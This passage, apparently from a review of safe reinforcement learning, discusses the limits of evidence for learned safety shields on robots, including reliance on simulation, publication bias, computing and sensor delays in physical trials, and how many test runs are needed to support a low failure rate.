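All the failure counts above come from simulations rather than trials on physical robots or incident reports from deployed products, so they don't measure how often learned shields fail in use. Kwon and colleagues list the lack of physical tests as a limitation of their work and warn that people may trust probabilistic guarantees outside the conditions where they apply.

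Publication habits may make shields look safer than they are. A company has little reason to publish a failed pilot, and a paper about a new method is easier to publish if the method works. Researchers may also drop environments where no useful shield exists. Even in published work, averages can hide individual failures, and end-of-training results can hide early ones, such as those under Goodall and Belardinelli's Gaussian-process shield. Kwon and colleagues recommend reporting failure cases and how often the shield is triggered. Reports should also give the number of episodes and the number of violations for each trained policy.

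Physical trials can reveal problems that a simulation leaves out. Unlike a simulator, a moving robot can't pause while the shield calculates. In Kwon and colleagues' tests, the shield and the adaptive model increased the computing time per episode by 5% to 45%. Sensor readings also arrive late. The driving shield in *Towards Responsible AI* allowed for delayed observations, but this made it even more cautious.

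A designer can rarely collect enough physical runs to confirm a low risk directly. Supporting a limit of 1% with 299 one-hour runs without a violation takes more than 12 days of continuous operation. But a robot that makes ten decisions a second produces 36,000 transitions an hour, and the designer can compare each one with the model's prediction. A few hours of driving on wet floors and close to harmless mock-ups of the real hazards can therefore expose a wrong model long before the first accident.
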